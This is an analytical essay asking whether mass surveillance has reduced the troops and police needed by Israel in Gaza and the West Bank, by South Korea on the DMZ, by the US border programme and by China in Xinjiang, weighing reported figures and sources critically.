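The larger change was to put Israeli troops on the other side of the fence. The Irish Times (2025) describes a strategy of letting no potential threat establish itself on Israel's borders, which led to operations in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria. Ynet's *IDF deploys 162nd Division to Beit Hanoun amid Gaza offensive* reports that by early 2025 the military was sending the division, with reinforcements, to a single town on Gaza's northern edge. A division normally has thousands of soldiers, while the 14 companies on the line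 in October 2023 averaged 48 each. The comparison overstates how many troops are needed to guard the border, since the division was there to fight a war. But Israeli troops initially stayed in about half of the Gaza Strip under the ceasefire of October 2025, and holding that territory also takes far more people than watching it from a control room.

Israel is building another barrier along about 500 kilometers of its eastern border, at an estimated cost of $1.7 billion. The plan includes a new territorial army division to secure much of the area, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Construction on Eastern Border Security Barrier Begins*. The military also planned to install dozens of the remote guns in the West Bank, despite their poor performance on October 7. The guns may be more useful against one or two attackers at the entrance to a settlement than against an invasion.

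### South Korea

Around 2010, South Korea put unmanned towers with sensors and machine guns along its demilitarized zone with North Korea, according to StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026). The best-known sentry gun of that period, Samsung's SGR-A1, could spot and track people, but Samsung said the gun could not fire without an operator.

Sixteen years later, 22,000 soldiers still guarded the line. In 2026 the defense ministry announced that it would cut that number to 6,000 by 2040 and replace many of the soldiers with AI surveillance (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The defense minister said it had become "physically impossible" to keep hundreds of thousands of troops along the fence. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) also gives the shrinking population as a reason to replace human sentries. The plan is therefore better evidence that South Korea is short of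 soldiers than that machines can do their work.

The planned force would still be fairly dense. Cutting 22,000 soldiers to 6,000 along a line of about 250 kilometers would reduce the density from 88 per kilometer to 24, which is still at least twice what Israel had around Gaza on October 7. Whether technology replaces soldiers will depend on what happens to the other 16,000 posts. If South Korea turns them into reaction units and maintenance crews behind the line, much of the saving will disappear.

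False alarms have been a problem there too. On January 1, 2022, a man climbed the southern fence and crossed into North Korea. The military later said its cameras had filmed him and an alarm had sounded, but the soldiers who went to check found nothing wrong. The government agreed the next month to upgrade the system with AI, according to Aju Business Daily. South Korea's arms procurement agency expects that software able to tell people from animals will minimize false alarms (The Korea Times (2024)). It also told Janes that new thermal cameras, installed by December 2024, had reduced the security gaps caused by false alarms and aging equipment. The agency buys these systems, so it isn't a neutral judge, and it gave no alarm rates.

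South Korea also plans to start rebuilding one of the guard posts it demolished under a 2018 agreement with the North, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*.

### The American virtual fence

In 2005, the Department of Homeland Security conceived SBInet, a network of sensors and cameras to watch the US border with Mexico. According to GAO, the department spent nearly $1 billion and covered 53 miles of Arizona's border before it cancelled further purchases in January 2011. At that rate, about $19 million per mile, the whole 1,969-mile border would have cost $37 billion, though part of the first billion paid for one-time development.

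SBInet failed for different reasons than the Gaza barrier, which was overrun. GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* reports that over 17 months of testing, engineers generally found new defects faster than they fixed old ones. The department concluded that the program was neither cost-effective nor viable and turned to existing equipment chosen for each stretch of terrain. Even if SBInet had worked reliably, it would only have detected people, and Border Patrol agents would still have had to go out and stop them. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing after the cancellation, a speaker described technology as one part of a solution that had to include manpower.

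### A barrier that freed some battalions

Israel's barrier along the West Bank reduced the number of guards, at least for a while. In December 2022 the army had 26 battalions in the West Bank, some of them at gaps through which Palestinians entered Israel without permits. JNS reports that the army later cut the force from 23 battalions to 21 because it had built new sections of the barrier, and planned to cut it to 19 in early 2023. If a battalion had 300 to 500 soldiers, the full cut of four battalions would total 1,200 to 2,000 soldiers.

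Concrete and wire substituted for soldiers here. This worked partly because many of the people crossing were looking for jobs and had no explosives or drones, so a barrier could turn most of them back without a battle. It reduced only the number of soldiers needed to fill the gaps. Raids and patrols inside the West Bank needed as many troops as before, and by October 2023 the army was sending more soldiers there again.

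## Has surveillance reduced the troops needed in the West Bank and Gaza?

Israel has watched Palestinians with cameras, face recognition and phone intercepts for years, yet in July 2026 it had twice as many battalions in the West Bank as at the end of 2021. In Gaza it relied heavily on sensors and intelligence until Hamas broke through the barrier in October 2023. Three years later it held about two-thirds of Gaza with two divisions. Violence rose over the same period, so surveillance may still have replaced some soldiers, but too few to offset the growing demand for them.

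### From a photograph to an arrest

A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021), describes an Israeli military database called Wolf Pack. According to a former soldier who knew the system, it has a profile of virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, family history, education and a security rating. Soldiers can open Wolf Pack only on desktop computers in secure places, so patrols use a smaller version on their phones, called Blue Wolf.

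A soldier photographs someone's face with the Blue Wolf app, which looks for a matching profile. If it finds one, the screen flashes green to let the person pass, yellow to detain them or red to arrest them immediately, and the soldier has to carry out the instruction. The Post relied on a screenshot of the app and on six former soldiers who had given accounts to Breaking the Silence, a veterans' group that opposes the occupation. The Post interviewed two of the six itself. This is good evidence of how the app worked but not of how often a match led to an arrest.

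Another system, Red Wolf, scans faces automatically at checkpoints. According to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), witnesses first came across it in 2022 at Checkpoint 56 in Hebron, which has two turnstiles and at least 24 cameras on the outside. Red Wolf records even people who never registered. A resident told Amnesty International that soldiers can stop people from going home if their names aren't in the database.

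The military has also covered Hebron with cameras and radars, a network it calls Hebron Smart City. One neighborhood has a camera about every 300 feet. A father who lives there told the Post that his six-year-old daughter dropped a teaspoon from the roof deck, and soldiers soon arrived to cite him for throwing stones. If his account is accurate, soldiers went to the house because of the cameras and would otherwise have had no reason to go.

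The military told the Post that its routine operations were part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve Palestinians' quality of life. *Israel expands use of facial recognition tools in West Bank* (Levy, 2021) relays the military's description of Blue Wolf as a tool for flagging terrorist activity in real time. The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* reports that the military responded to Amnesty's findings by saying it carried out "necessary security and intelligence operations". Amnesty considers the systems part of an apartheid regime and doesn't accept that security needs justify them. The Jerusalem Post reported that an American law firm audited one Israeli supplier's face recognition and confirmed its use at checkpoints, but rejected claims that it was part of a mass surveillance program. The audit doesn't settle the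 argument about Blue Wolf because it came before the soldiers described that system.

Some Israeli supporters of the technology have promised "frictionless" control, using the army's word for contact between soldiers and residents that can turn violent. The best example is at the main crossings into Israel, where kiosks have scanned Palestinians' faces and ID cards since 2019 to check their permits. A kiosk can plausibly do the job of a soldier who compared papers by hand. In Hebron, the military called its network a "breakthrough" for security, but the description quoted by the Post covers what the sensors detect, not how many soldiers they free.

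### Patrols, checkpoints and arrests

Soldiers had to take many of Blue Wolf's photographs. In 2020, patrols in Hebron did this on daily missions that often lasted eight hours. One former soldier said his unit had to take at least 1,500 photographs a week, and the units that took the most won prizes such as a night off. Assuming four soldiers went out for eight hours every day, they spent 224 soldier-hours a week on patrol, or about nine minutes per photograph. They would have done some of this patrolling anyway, because commanders also wanted to make the army's presence felt. But Haaretz's *Have You Heard About Blue Wolf?* (2021) describes combat soldiers going out on patrol and detaining Palestinians to photograph them.

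About 33,000 Palestinians and 800 settlers live in H2, the part of Hebron under full Israeli control. In 2019 the United Nations counted 21 permanently staffed checkpoints there, six of them with face recognition. If each had three soldiers on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts, the 21 checkpoints needed 189 soldiers, or 5.7 per 1,000 Palestinian residents, not counting cover for leave. Face recognition might let a checkpoint operate with two soldiers on duty instead of three, but the six checkpoints that had it were still permanently staffed.

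Settlers also do some of the checking. Volunteer guards use an app called White Wolf to scan Palestinians' ID cards before letting them into a settlement to work. This may spare a soldier, but the check still requires a guard.

Arresting suspects takes far more people than identifying them. A database can supply a suspect's address, but soldiers still have to drive there, surround the house, search it and take the suspect away. Between September 25 and November 8, 2026, two brigades in the southern West Bank carried out more than 1,500 operations and arrested more than 140 suspects, according to JNS's *IDF completes more than 1,500 counterterrorism operations in Judea, Samaria since September* (2026). That is about 34 operations a day and roughly one arrest for every 11.

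### A million calls an hour

Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, also listens to Palestinians' phone calls. In *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, Davies and Abraham (2025) report that Microsoft's chief executive agreed in late 2021 to give the unit its own area in Azure, the company's cloud service. The unit then built a system that records and stores millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. According to Arab News' *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025), people familiar with the system said officers had used the calls to find bombing targets in Gaza, and to blackmail people, detain them or justify their killing after the fact.

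In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August it hired a law firm to review the new allegations. In September its president announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). This makes the account of the storage system much more credible, though Microsoft could not confirm how officers used the stored data because it did not read it. The unit reportedly planned to move the calls to Amazon's cloud, and the military did not comment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend any remaining business that contributed to abuses.

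People in the unit used the phrase "a million calls an hour" for the project. If the average call lasts two minutes, that is about 33,000 hours of talk every hour, and an army would need about 33,000 people listening at any moment to hear it all. No army has ever had that many listeners, so the software makes a new kind of surveillance possible rather than replacing people who already did the job.

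Surveillance also creates new work. Israel doesn't publish the number of analysts and translators who handle intercepted calls, so all the rates in this example are invented. Suppose software picks out one call in 10,000 and a translator needs five minutes to check it. The translators then check 2,400 calls a day, which takes 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts. If one checked call in a hundred leads to a raid, and each raid takes 20 soldiers four hours, the 24 raids a day take 240 shifts. Better software could halve the translators' work, but that would reduce the total by less than 5 percent. If it also found more suspects, the total would go up.

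### Lavender

The strongest evidence that software has replaced human labor in this conflict concerns Lavender, a system that listed people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

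Officers checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 percent of them correct. After that, according to the report, the army largely accepted the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Other software alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, and the air force could then bomb the home.

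One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour per name, the same list would take 4,625 shifts. But much of that saving came from doing less checking, rather than from a machine checking as well as a person. With an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 of the people on the list would not have been militants, and confirming that a target was male would have caught few of those mistakes.

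The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to review each target independently. If this is accurate, the system saved much less labor. The officers' accounts are detailed and agree with one another, but they are anonymous, and the military has not released records that would show how long the reviews took.

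Even if the officers are right, Lavender replaced people only in finding targets. It did not give Israel control of the neighborhoods that were bombed, and Israel sent in ground troops to take them.

### Battalions in the West Bank

Reporters usually count the troops in the West Bank in battalions. The table combines figures from Ben Yishai's *IDF readiness for war compromised by West Bank tension*, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF doubles West Bank forces, chief Eyal Zamir blasts 'politicized' budget clash*, Ynetnews and The Jerusalem Post (2026). It also includes the planned cut that JNS reported after Israel extended its West Bank barrier.

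| Date | Battalions | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 13 | Patrols had used Blue Wolf for about two years |
| 2022 | 25 | Red Wolf appeared in Hebron; attacks and raids increased |
| Early 2023 (planned) | 19 | New sections of barrier closed gaps |
| Before October 7, 2023 | about 11 | The Post's estimate, given in 2026 |
| July 2026 | 24, then 26 | Palestinians and settlers carried out attacks |

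The estimate of 11 is hard to reconcile with the others. It may count only the usual force, without reinforcements, since the Post adds that the number at times rose to between 15 and 20. Using 11 or 13 makes little difference to the comparison, because the July 2026 force was about double either figure.

If a battalion has 300 to 500 soldiers, the 13 battalions at the end of 2021 would have had 3,900 to 6,500 soldiers, and the 26 in July 2026 would have had 7,800 to 13,000. For about three million Palestinians, that is 1.3 to 2.2 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants in 2021 and 2.6 to 4.3 in 2026. Both ratios are far below the counterinsurgency rule of 20 per 1,000, but that alone doesn't show that surveillance has replaced most of the troops Israel would otherwise need.

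But the battalion count excludes the Border Police, special forces, the Shin Bet security service and armed volunteers in the settlements. It also excludes the Palestinian Authority's security forces, which do much of the ordinary policing in Palestinian cities. If the Authority has 30,000 people in those forces, they add 10 per 1,000 inhabitants. Israel can also send reinforcements within hours, which foreign occupiers usually can't do. Surveillance may account for part of what remains, but the figures don't show how much.

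### Why the comparison can't isolate technology

Population growth explains little of the increase. The number of Palestinians in the West Bank probably grew by about a tenth after 2021, which would have raised 13 battalions to 14 or 15 if troop numbers had grown at the same rate. The settler population, now more than half a million, also grew, and settlers have built new outposts that soldiers have to protect or police. Central Command officials told the Post that violence from unauthorized outposts was making it increasingly difficult to keep order.

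The violence changed much more. In March 2022, after attacks killed 20 people in Israeli cities, the army began Operation Break the Wave. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israeli forces had arrested more than 3,000 suspects by about the end of that year. Late that year, Ben Yishai put the number of Palestinians killed in 2022 at over 100. The Palestinian health ministry, cited by MINA, counted at least 996 killed by Israeli forces and settlers in the West Bank in roughly two years from October 2023, or about 500 a year. The army may have sent more soldiers in response to this violence, and their raids also contributed to it.

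Surveillance may have increased the number of soldiers needed. ACLED (2025), an organization that tracks political violence, says the daily raids of 2022 relied on intelligence to find militants. An army that learns the names and addresses of more suspects will probably carry out more raids, even if each raid requires less searching.

There is also no clear date on which the technology arrived. According to Amnesty, Israeli forces began testing biometric identification on Palestinians in 1999, first in Gaza and later in the West Bank. To measure the effect of Blue Wolf or Red Wolf, a researcher would need two similar districts, only one of which had the system, or staffing records for the same checkpoints before and after it was introduced. Without such evidence, it remains possible that the army would have needed 30 battalions in 2026, instead of 26, if it had not had these systems.

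Some of the soldiers were dealing with people the surveillance systems don't cover. In August 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, sent the Golani and Paratroopers brigades to reinforce the West Bank, warning that violence by Jewish extremists was out of control. The databases Amnesty describes contain only Palestinians, so they can't help soldiers identify a settler who sets fire to a mosque.

### Hebron and the northern camps

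Hebron is where surveillance would be most likely to replace soldiers in the West Bank, but the army still sent troops from its 98th Division into the city after an attack killed two soldiers in the fall of 2026. Ynetnews' *IDF expands West Bank operations with counterterrorism raids as Hebron offensive continues* reports that the troops searched for weapons with limited success while thousands of Palestinians left their homes. Zamir thought the army should consider ending the operation, but the government insisted on continuing it, partly as a deterrent and partly to find the attackers' weapons. The operation did not fully test what the cameras can do, because they are densest in H2 and most of the city lies outside it. The deployment was also partly a political decision.

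Israel has kept troops inside Jenin and Tulkarm, two refugee camps in the northern West Bank that it seized in 2025. According to Ynetnews' *IDF calls up reservists as Israel bolsters security in West Bank*, the defense minister decided to leave two battalions there, and warnings of attacks have fallen by "tens of percent". The army had repeatedly raided the camps based on intelligence. It now attributes the calm to keeping soldiers there, but most residents had to leave, which must also have reduced the number of attacks.

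All these deployments take soldiers away from training. Before 2022, units alternated 17 weeks of training with 17 weeks of operational duty. Ben Yishai reports that the larger West Bank force disrupted that cycle, and that security officials feared the army would enter its next war unprepared.

### Holding two-thirds of Gaza

In Gaza, Israel came closest to controlling a population without soldiers among it. After withdrawing in 2005, it watched the territory from outside, controlled most of its borders and struck from the air. *IDF advances Yellow Line deeper into Gaza, Palestinian reports say* (Ben Kimon and Halabi, 2026) describes a doctrine built on superior intelligence and technology, under which troops defended the border and entered Gaza only when necessary. Four battalions were on that border when Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023.

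Israel mobilized about 300,000 reservists for all fronts within 48 hours of the attack, according to Fabian, in *IDF plans shorter reserve duty, more training for standing forces in 2027*. Reservists who were called up served an average of 94 days in 2024 and 78 in 2025. These numbers include service in Lebanon and elsewhere, so only part of it was for Gaza.

The ceasefire of October 2025 left Israel in control of 53 percent of Gaza, east of a boundary called the Yellow Line. Israel has since moved the line forward. Ben Kimon and Halabi put the Israeli share at about 64 percent in October 2026, with two divisions and about 30 outposts. The Times of Israel's *IDF completes Yellow Line barrier in south Gaza* put it at around 70 percent by December, while Shafaq News' *Israel completes barrier along Gaza's Yellow Line* (2026) cites figures of 60 and 67 percent.

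Soldiers hold this area by controlling the main routes, manning the outposts and searching for tunnels. They have also dug a ditch and built an earth embankment along the southern part of the line. Gaza covers about 365 square kilometers, so in October there was roughly one outpost for every 8 square kilometers of Israeli-held ground. Patrols, drones and cameras presumably watch the land between outposts, which may well reduce the number of soldiers needed. But nearly all of Gaza's two million Palestinians live on the other side of the line. The two divisions are therefore holding largely empty ground, which is much easier than policing the people who used to live there.

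Ben Kimon and Halabi report that Israel has added about 30 battalions to its operational force and lengthened compulsory service to 32 months so that it can keep troops in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria. Military need doesn't explain all the troops in Gaza, because some Israeli politicians want the land there for other reasons.

The Israeli military plans to reduce its deployed battalions across all fronts from 75 to 67 in 2027, according to UA.News' *Israel plans to reduce number of battalions to 67 in 2027*. It had between 34 and 38 before the war. Kempinski (2026), in *IDF overhaul*, reports that the cuts include Gaza and the West Bank, and that the army attributes them to exhausted soldiers, worn equipment and missed training. The army does not cite better surveillance as a reason. It intends to keep more than ten battalions permanently on the Gaza border, up from the original four, according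 to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF plans to cut reserve duty to 58 days, reduce battalions*.

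## Did mass surveillance replace police in Xinjiang?

Xinjiang, a region of about 23 million people in northwestern China, is a better test than the West Bank of whether machines can replace police. The Chinese government controlled all of it, faced little armed resistance, and spent heavily on cameras and databases to watch the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples who live there. Yet it advertised about 100,000 security jobs in one year while introducing its main surveillance system. Many checkpoints and police stations disappeared after 2019. By then the courts had sent hundreds of thousands of people to prison, which probably explains the change better than the cameras do.

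### From an electricity meter to an interrogation

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the police data system that flags people in Xinjiang for investigation. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a 2019 Human Rights Watch report. The organization obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to communicate with the system, and a Berlin security company reverse engineered the app. The investigators read the app's source code and recreated many of its screens, but they had no password and never connected to the central system. Their reconstruction is therefore strong evidence of what officials had to do, but weaker evidence of how the system chose people to flag.

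When a household uses more electricity than normal, the app sends an official the meter reading and the dates. The official looks into the reason, picks it from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation and "no explanation", and decides whether the police should investigate further. The system also sends an alert when the person buying gasoline isn't the car's registered owner, which it can detect because gas stations read license plates and make drivers swipe their ID cards. Phones, cars and ID cards that stop appearing in the records also trigger alerts.

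| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Cameras, checkpoints, phone sensors, gas stations and electricity records feed the system | Machines, plus officials who type in personal details |
| Flagging | The system compares the data with its rules | Software |
| Giving the order | An "investigative mission" appears on an official's phone | Software, sometimes a supervisor |
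| Visiting or questioning | An official talks to the person or relatives and may search a phone | Person |
| Reporting back | The official fills in a form and judges whether the person is suspicious | Person |
| Deciding on detention | Officials go through lists of suspects | Person |
| Arresting and guarding | Police take the person away and guards hold them | Person |

Much of the flagging seems to follow simple "if this, then investigate" rules. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced methods.

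People also do part of the first step. Officials recorded residents' height, blood type, political affiliation and many other details during home visits, on the street and in detention camps. According to *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus 2023), a guide to the region's security forces, neighborhood volunteers were each responsible for about ten households and noted who prayed, smoked or drank.

The system's checks could also frighten people into doing things that made them suspects. A woman living abroad told Human Rights Watch that an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. Her mother said 11 years, but the official insisted it was seven, and she panicked and hung up. She then got a new SIM card using her son's ID card, and two days later the authorities detained them both.

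In one week of June 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, according to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. If two officials spent three hours on each person flagged (an invented figure), the investigations took about 146,000 hours, or 3,700 full-time jobs. That excludes routine alerts about meters and phones, but investigating flags probably still occupied only a small part of a police force that had grown to around 100,000, and most of the rest were on the street.

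### Counting advertised police jobs

Chen Quanguo became the Communist Party's chief in Xinjiang in August 2016, after five years in the same post in Tibet. He brought from Tibet the "convenience police station", a small street-corner post that offered phone charging and umbrellas but existed mainly to watch the neighborhood. These stations stood every 300 to 500 meters in the centers of Kashgar and Urumqi, the regional capital.

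Xinjiang doesn't publish the size of its police force, so researchers estimate it from job advertisements. Zenz and Leibold collected postings from hundreds of government websites for *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* (2017). In *Chen Quanguo*, a September 2017 article in China Brief, they counted 90,866 security posts advertised in Chen's first year, 95 percent of them for assistant police at the new stations. Assistant police work on contract, need little education and have no power of arrest. A later count put the first year's total at 100,680.

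In *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, written testimony to the US Congress, Zenz (2018) explains how he and Leibold estimated the size of the force from advertisements.

1. They assumed that in 2007 Xinjiang had 75 percent as many police per inhabitant as the country as a whole, which gives 21,480.
2. They added 75 percent of the police jobs advertised from 2008 to August 2017, on the assumption that the rest stayed empty.
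3. They subtracted 3 percent a year for retirement, death and other departures.

The result was 112,886 police in Xinjiang, or 478 per 100,000 people, compared with an estimated 212 per 100,000 in all of China. The national rate looks too high, because the estimate it is based on, 2.625 million police, works out at roughly 190 per 100,000 for a population of about 1.39 billion. The lower rate would make the difference between Xinjiang and the country larger.

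The share of posts filled matters more. In a sample of 12 recruitment rounds for assistant police in 2017, officials filled 63 percent of the places on average, and some rounds for the new stations filled about 40 percent. The next table applies those shares to the 97,629 police posts from Chen's first year and keeps the rest of the estimate unchanged.

| Share of first-year posts filled | Police in 2017 | Per 100,000 people |
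|---|---|---|
| 75% (Zenz and Leibold) | 112,886 | 478 |
| 63% | about 101,000 | about 430 |
| 40% | about 79,000 | about 330 |

Even the lowest of these is more than 1.5 times the national figure. The count leaves out the intelligence service and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. Advertisements may miss people hired in other ways, and the starting figure for 2007 is partly a guess. But none of these problems could plausibly turn the enormous growth of 2016 and 2017 into a decline.

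The staffing of the stations is less certain. China Brief estimates that Xinjiang had 7,500 stations and was advertising about 12 assistant police posts for each. That makes 90,000 posts, almost exactly the total advertised, but the 12 may have been calculated by dividing that total by the number of stations, in which case the match is not independent evidence. Local documents show that staffing varied. Stations in Hotan Prefecture had six officers, three on each 12-hour shift, while those in Aksu had 20 to 30. Reuters' *Uighur heartland transformed into security state* reports that Chen was hiring some 30,000 officers for the stations, which fits the number of posts advertised in 2016 alone.

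Six officers are very few for a station that never closes, since each would have to work 84 hours a week to keep three on duty. At 40 hours a week each, that would take 12 or 13 officers, so 12 per station is at least realistic.

### Why the cameras didn't reduce the hiring

The technology and the police force grew together. Annual investment in Xinjiang's information and communications sector rose from 5.1 billion yuan in 2013 to 10.1 billion in 2014 and 13.6 billion in 2016, though not all of that money went to surveillance. The authorities also began to advertise jobs for people to watch video in 2014 and to monitor the internet in 2015.

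By 2016 Urumqi had more than 160,000 security cameras and 1,000 people to monitor them around the clock. If they each worked 40 hours a week, about 240 were on duty at any time, with about 670 cameras each. Nobody can watch 670 feeds at once, so most of the footage must have gone unwatched unless software picked it out or someone searched for it later. As with Israel's phone intercepts, the equipment recorded far more than any police force would have hired people to monitor.

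The same city had about 86,000 people in "grid management", or 86 for each person who watched video. The system divided the city into 6,281 small zones and assigned police, assistants and volunteers to patrol each one. According to Zenz, assistant police mainly patrolled and staffed checkpoints. He concluded that official accounts overstated how much of the work technology was doing.

Response times help explain the need for so many people. In February 2017 Chen told the new police to reach any sign of trouble in under a minute. If stations are 500 meters apart, an officer may have to run 250 meters, which takes a minute at 15 kilometers an hour. Cameras can alert the officer sooner but can't shorten the run, so a city that wants police to arrive that quickly still needs a station every few hundred meters.

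Some of the hiring was meant to provide work as well as surveillance. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019) describes the jobs themselves as a way to keep order, because they gave poorly educated Uyghurs a steady income and made them police their own people. Advertised pay averaged around 4,700 yuan a month in 2017, far above what most small private firms paid. A government that wants to create jobs has little reason to automate them, so the number of posts overstates how many people the authorities needed for surveillance.

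According to an NPR report carried by LAist, shops in Urumqi also had to hire and pay their own guards, who wore red armbands and carried batons. These guards don't appear in any count of police.

### Officials in villages and homes

The authorities also used officials who weren't police. Under the *fanghuiju* program, which began in 2014, they sent 200,000 employees of government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit and watch residents regularly. In October 2016 they added the "Becoming Family" campaign, which required officials to stay in Muslim families' homes. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse. The visitors entered what they learned into apps, including the IJOP app.

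In a 2018 report, the organization wrote that more than a million officials had to spend at least five days in these homes every two months. That would put over 80,000 officials in other people's houses on an average day, not far short of the estimated number of police. The officials could see things that a camera outside could not, such as whether a family prayed.

Xinjiang's police, paramilitary People's Armed Police and 200,000 village officials together number between 16 and 22 per 1,000 inhabitants, close to the force densities of a counterinsurgency. The police alone come to 4.8 per 1,000, a little below the Indian forces in Punjab. Estimates of the People's Armed Police in the region run from 70,000 to 200,000, but the higher figure is doubtful. Carrdus supports it by multiplying seven units by 30,000 troops, although he compares those units to army regiments, which are much smaller.

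That range includes the American rule of thumb of 20 per 1,000, but the comparison is loose. The 200,000 officials were unarmed and may not all have served at the same time, but the total also omits shop guards, neighborhood volunteers and prison staff. Even so, Xinjiang is not an example of a government using computers to hold down a hostile population with only a few people.

### What the Chinese government says

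The government describes all this as a response to terrorism. Attacks by Uyghur militants had killed many civilians, including 43 people at a market in Urumqi in 2014. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, and officials said their systems targeted terrorists "with precision". An official in Hotan said that without the measures "hundreds will die", according to an AP report in the Macau Daily Times. The government calls the camps vocational training centers and says everyone in them had graduated by the end of 2019.

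Large attacks stopped. A China Brief article by two critics of the policy dates the last major one to September 2015, when attackers with knives killed 50 people at a coal mine. Chen arrived almost a year later. The government built the stations, expanded the IJOP and filled the camps at nearly the same time, so we can't tell from the later calm which of them mattered, and censorship makes attacks harder to count. The claim that the surveillance was precise is much weaker. Human Rights Watch found that the IJOP app marked people as suspicious for using WhatsApp, avoiding the front door or having a relative with a new phone number.

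### What changed after 2019

The police presence on the streets thinned out, but it is hard to say when. In May 2020, *The Police Region of Xinjiang* (Chang 2020) quoted an anonymous assistant policeman who said Urumqi had a checkpoint every 500 meters, each with more than two dozen officers. In October 2021, an AP reporter found that many checkpoints and police stations were gone. Daily Sabah's version of the report, *China relaxes grip on Uyghurs in Xinjiang, seeks tourism boost*, says many of the cameras were gone too.

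The most direct claim that machines took over comes from *After years of brutal repression, China's Communist Party tries to turn Xinjiang*, a 2023 report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, which says a vast network of facial-recognition cameras had replaced the police checkpoints. The reporter was on a tour organized by the Chinese government, and the article doesn't say how many cameras or police there were. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the AP's account of missing cameras, unless the newer ones were less conspicuous. More importantly, Urumqi already had its 160,000 cameras when police hiring peaked. If cameras alone could replace checkpoints, the authorities wouldn't have needed to build so many checkpoints in 2016 and 2017.

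Imprisonment is a better explanation. The camps closed in 2019, but Grose's *The Patient Labor of Assimilation* cites official statistics showing 540,826 prosecutions in Xinjiang between 2017 and early 2022, and a conservative estimate that 459,234 of the people prosecuted were still in custody. Chinese courts convict nearly everyone they try. Police don't have to check prisoners' phones or stop them on the street, and knowing what happened to them may deter their neighbors.

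Prisons need staff, so some of the labor probably moved from policing streets to guarding prisoners. Officers from other provinces who worked in Xinjiang in 2018 said there were far too few guards for the number of prisoners. If prisons employed one person for every 20 inmates, 459,000 inmates would require about 23,000 staff, still well below the number of police on the streets in 2017. Imprisoning people for many years may take less labor than watching them at home.

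Fear can reduce the work further, because a threat takes less manpower than a patrol once people have seen the authorities carry it out. Zhang Yabo, a former police officer who served in Xinjiang from 2014 to 2023, told Zenz that the authorities in his area received new detention quotas in early 2023 and held people for up to 15 days for offenses such as missing a flag-raising ceremony or owning dumbbells. Zenz writes in *Xinjiang’s Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended* (QOSHE) that Ma Xingrui, who replaced Chen in December 2021, abolished the most visible police tactics while forced labor and home visits continued.

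Zhang's account deserves some caution. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, which published *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China’s Police Apparatus Confirms Xinjiang Forced Labor*, campaigns against communist governments, and reports differ on whether Zhang left China in 2023 or 2025. But Zenz says he checked documents confirming Zhang's service, and Zhang's story of quotas and local pressure matches earlier leaks. Zhang also said police relied on several informants in each village, according to Turkistan Times' *Former Chinese Police Officer Exposes Endless Prison Cycle in East Turkestan*.

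Other motives may have contributed. The security campaign cost about $6 billion in the first half of 2017, more than half of the region's own income. Foreign governments had imposed sanctions, and China wanted tourists. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader* notes that researchers still disagree about how much outside criticism influenced the closing of the camps.

It isn't clear whether the police force became smaller. Zenz and Leibold's estimate stops in 2017, and the closure of street-corner stations doesn't show that their officers were dismissed. Village policing continued. Zhang did that job until 2023, and in 2024 the state magazine Beijing Review's *Glimpse into the daily work and life of police officers in Xinjiang* presented village officers as patient helpers of local people. China Change's *China’s Ministry of Public Security Issues a Three-Year Action Plan* (2023)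 describes a plan to give every village or urban grid block in the country its own police station by the end of 2025, so the ministry evidently still saw a need for local police alongside its cameras.

### Informants and cameras in the rest of China

China as a whole has fewer police per inhabitant than the United States had in the early 1990s, roughly 190 to 212 per 100,000 compared with 230. The political scientist Minxin Pei explains this in *The Sentinel State* (2024) by arguing that the Communist Party's organization carries out most of the surveillance and technology supplements it. Police officers, employers, universities and neighborhood committees all watch people on official lists, and they recruit others to report on them.

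Pei estimates that around 1 percent of China's population, perhaps as many as 15 million people, serve as informants. He bases this on figures disclosed by a few dozen local governments, which may not be typical. At the upper end, informants would outnumber the police by nearly six to one, but most have other jobs and some report little or nothing, so they amount to far fewer full-time workers. Still, the party built this network before facial recognition was available, so a low number of police is poor evidence of automation.

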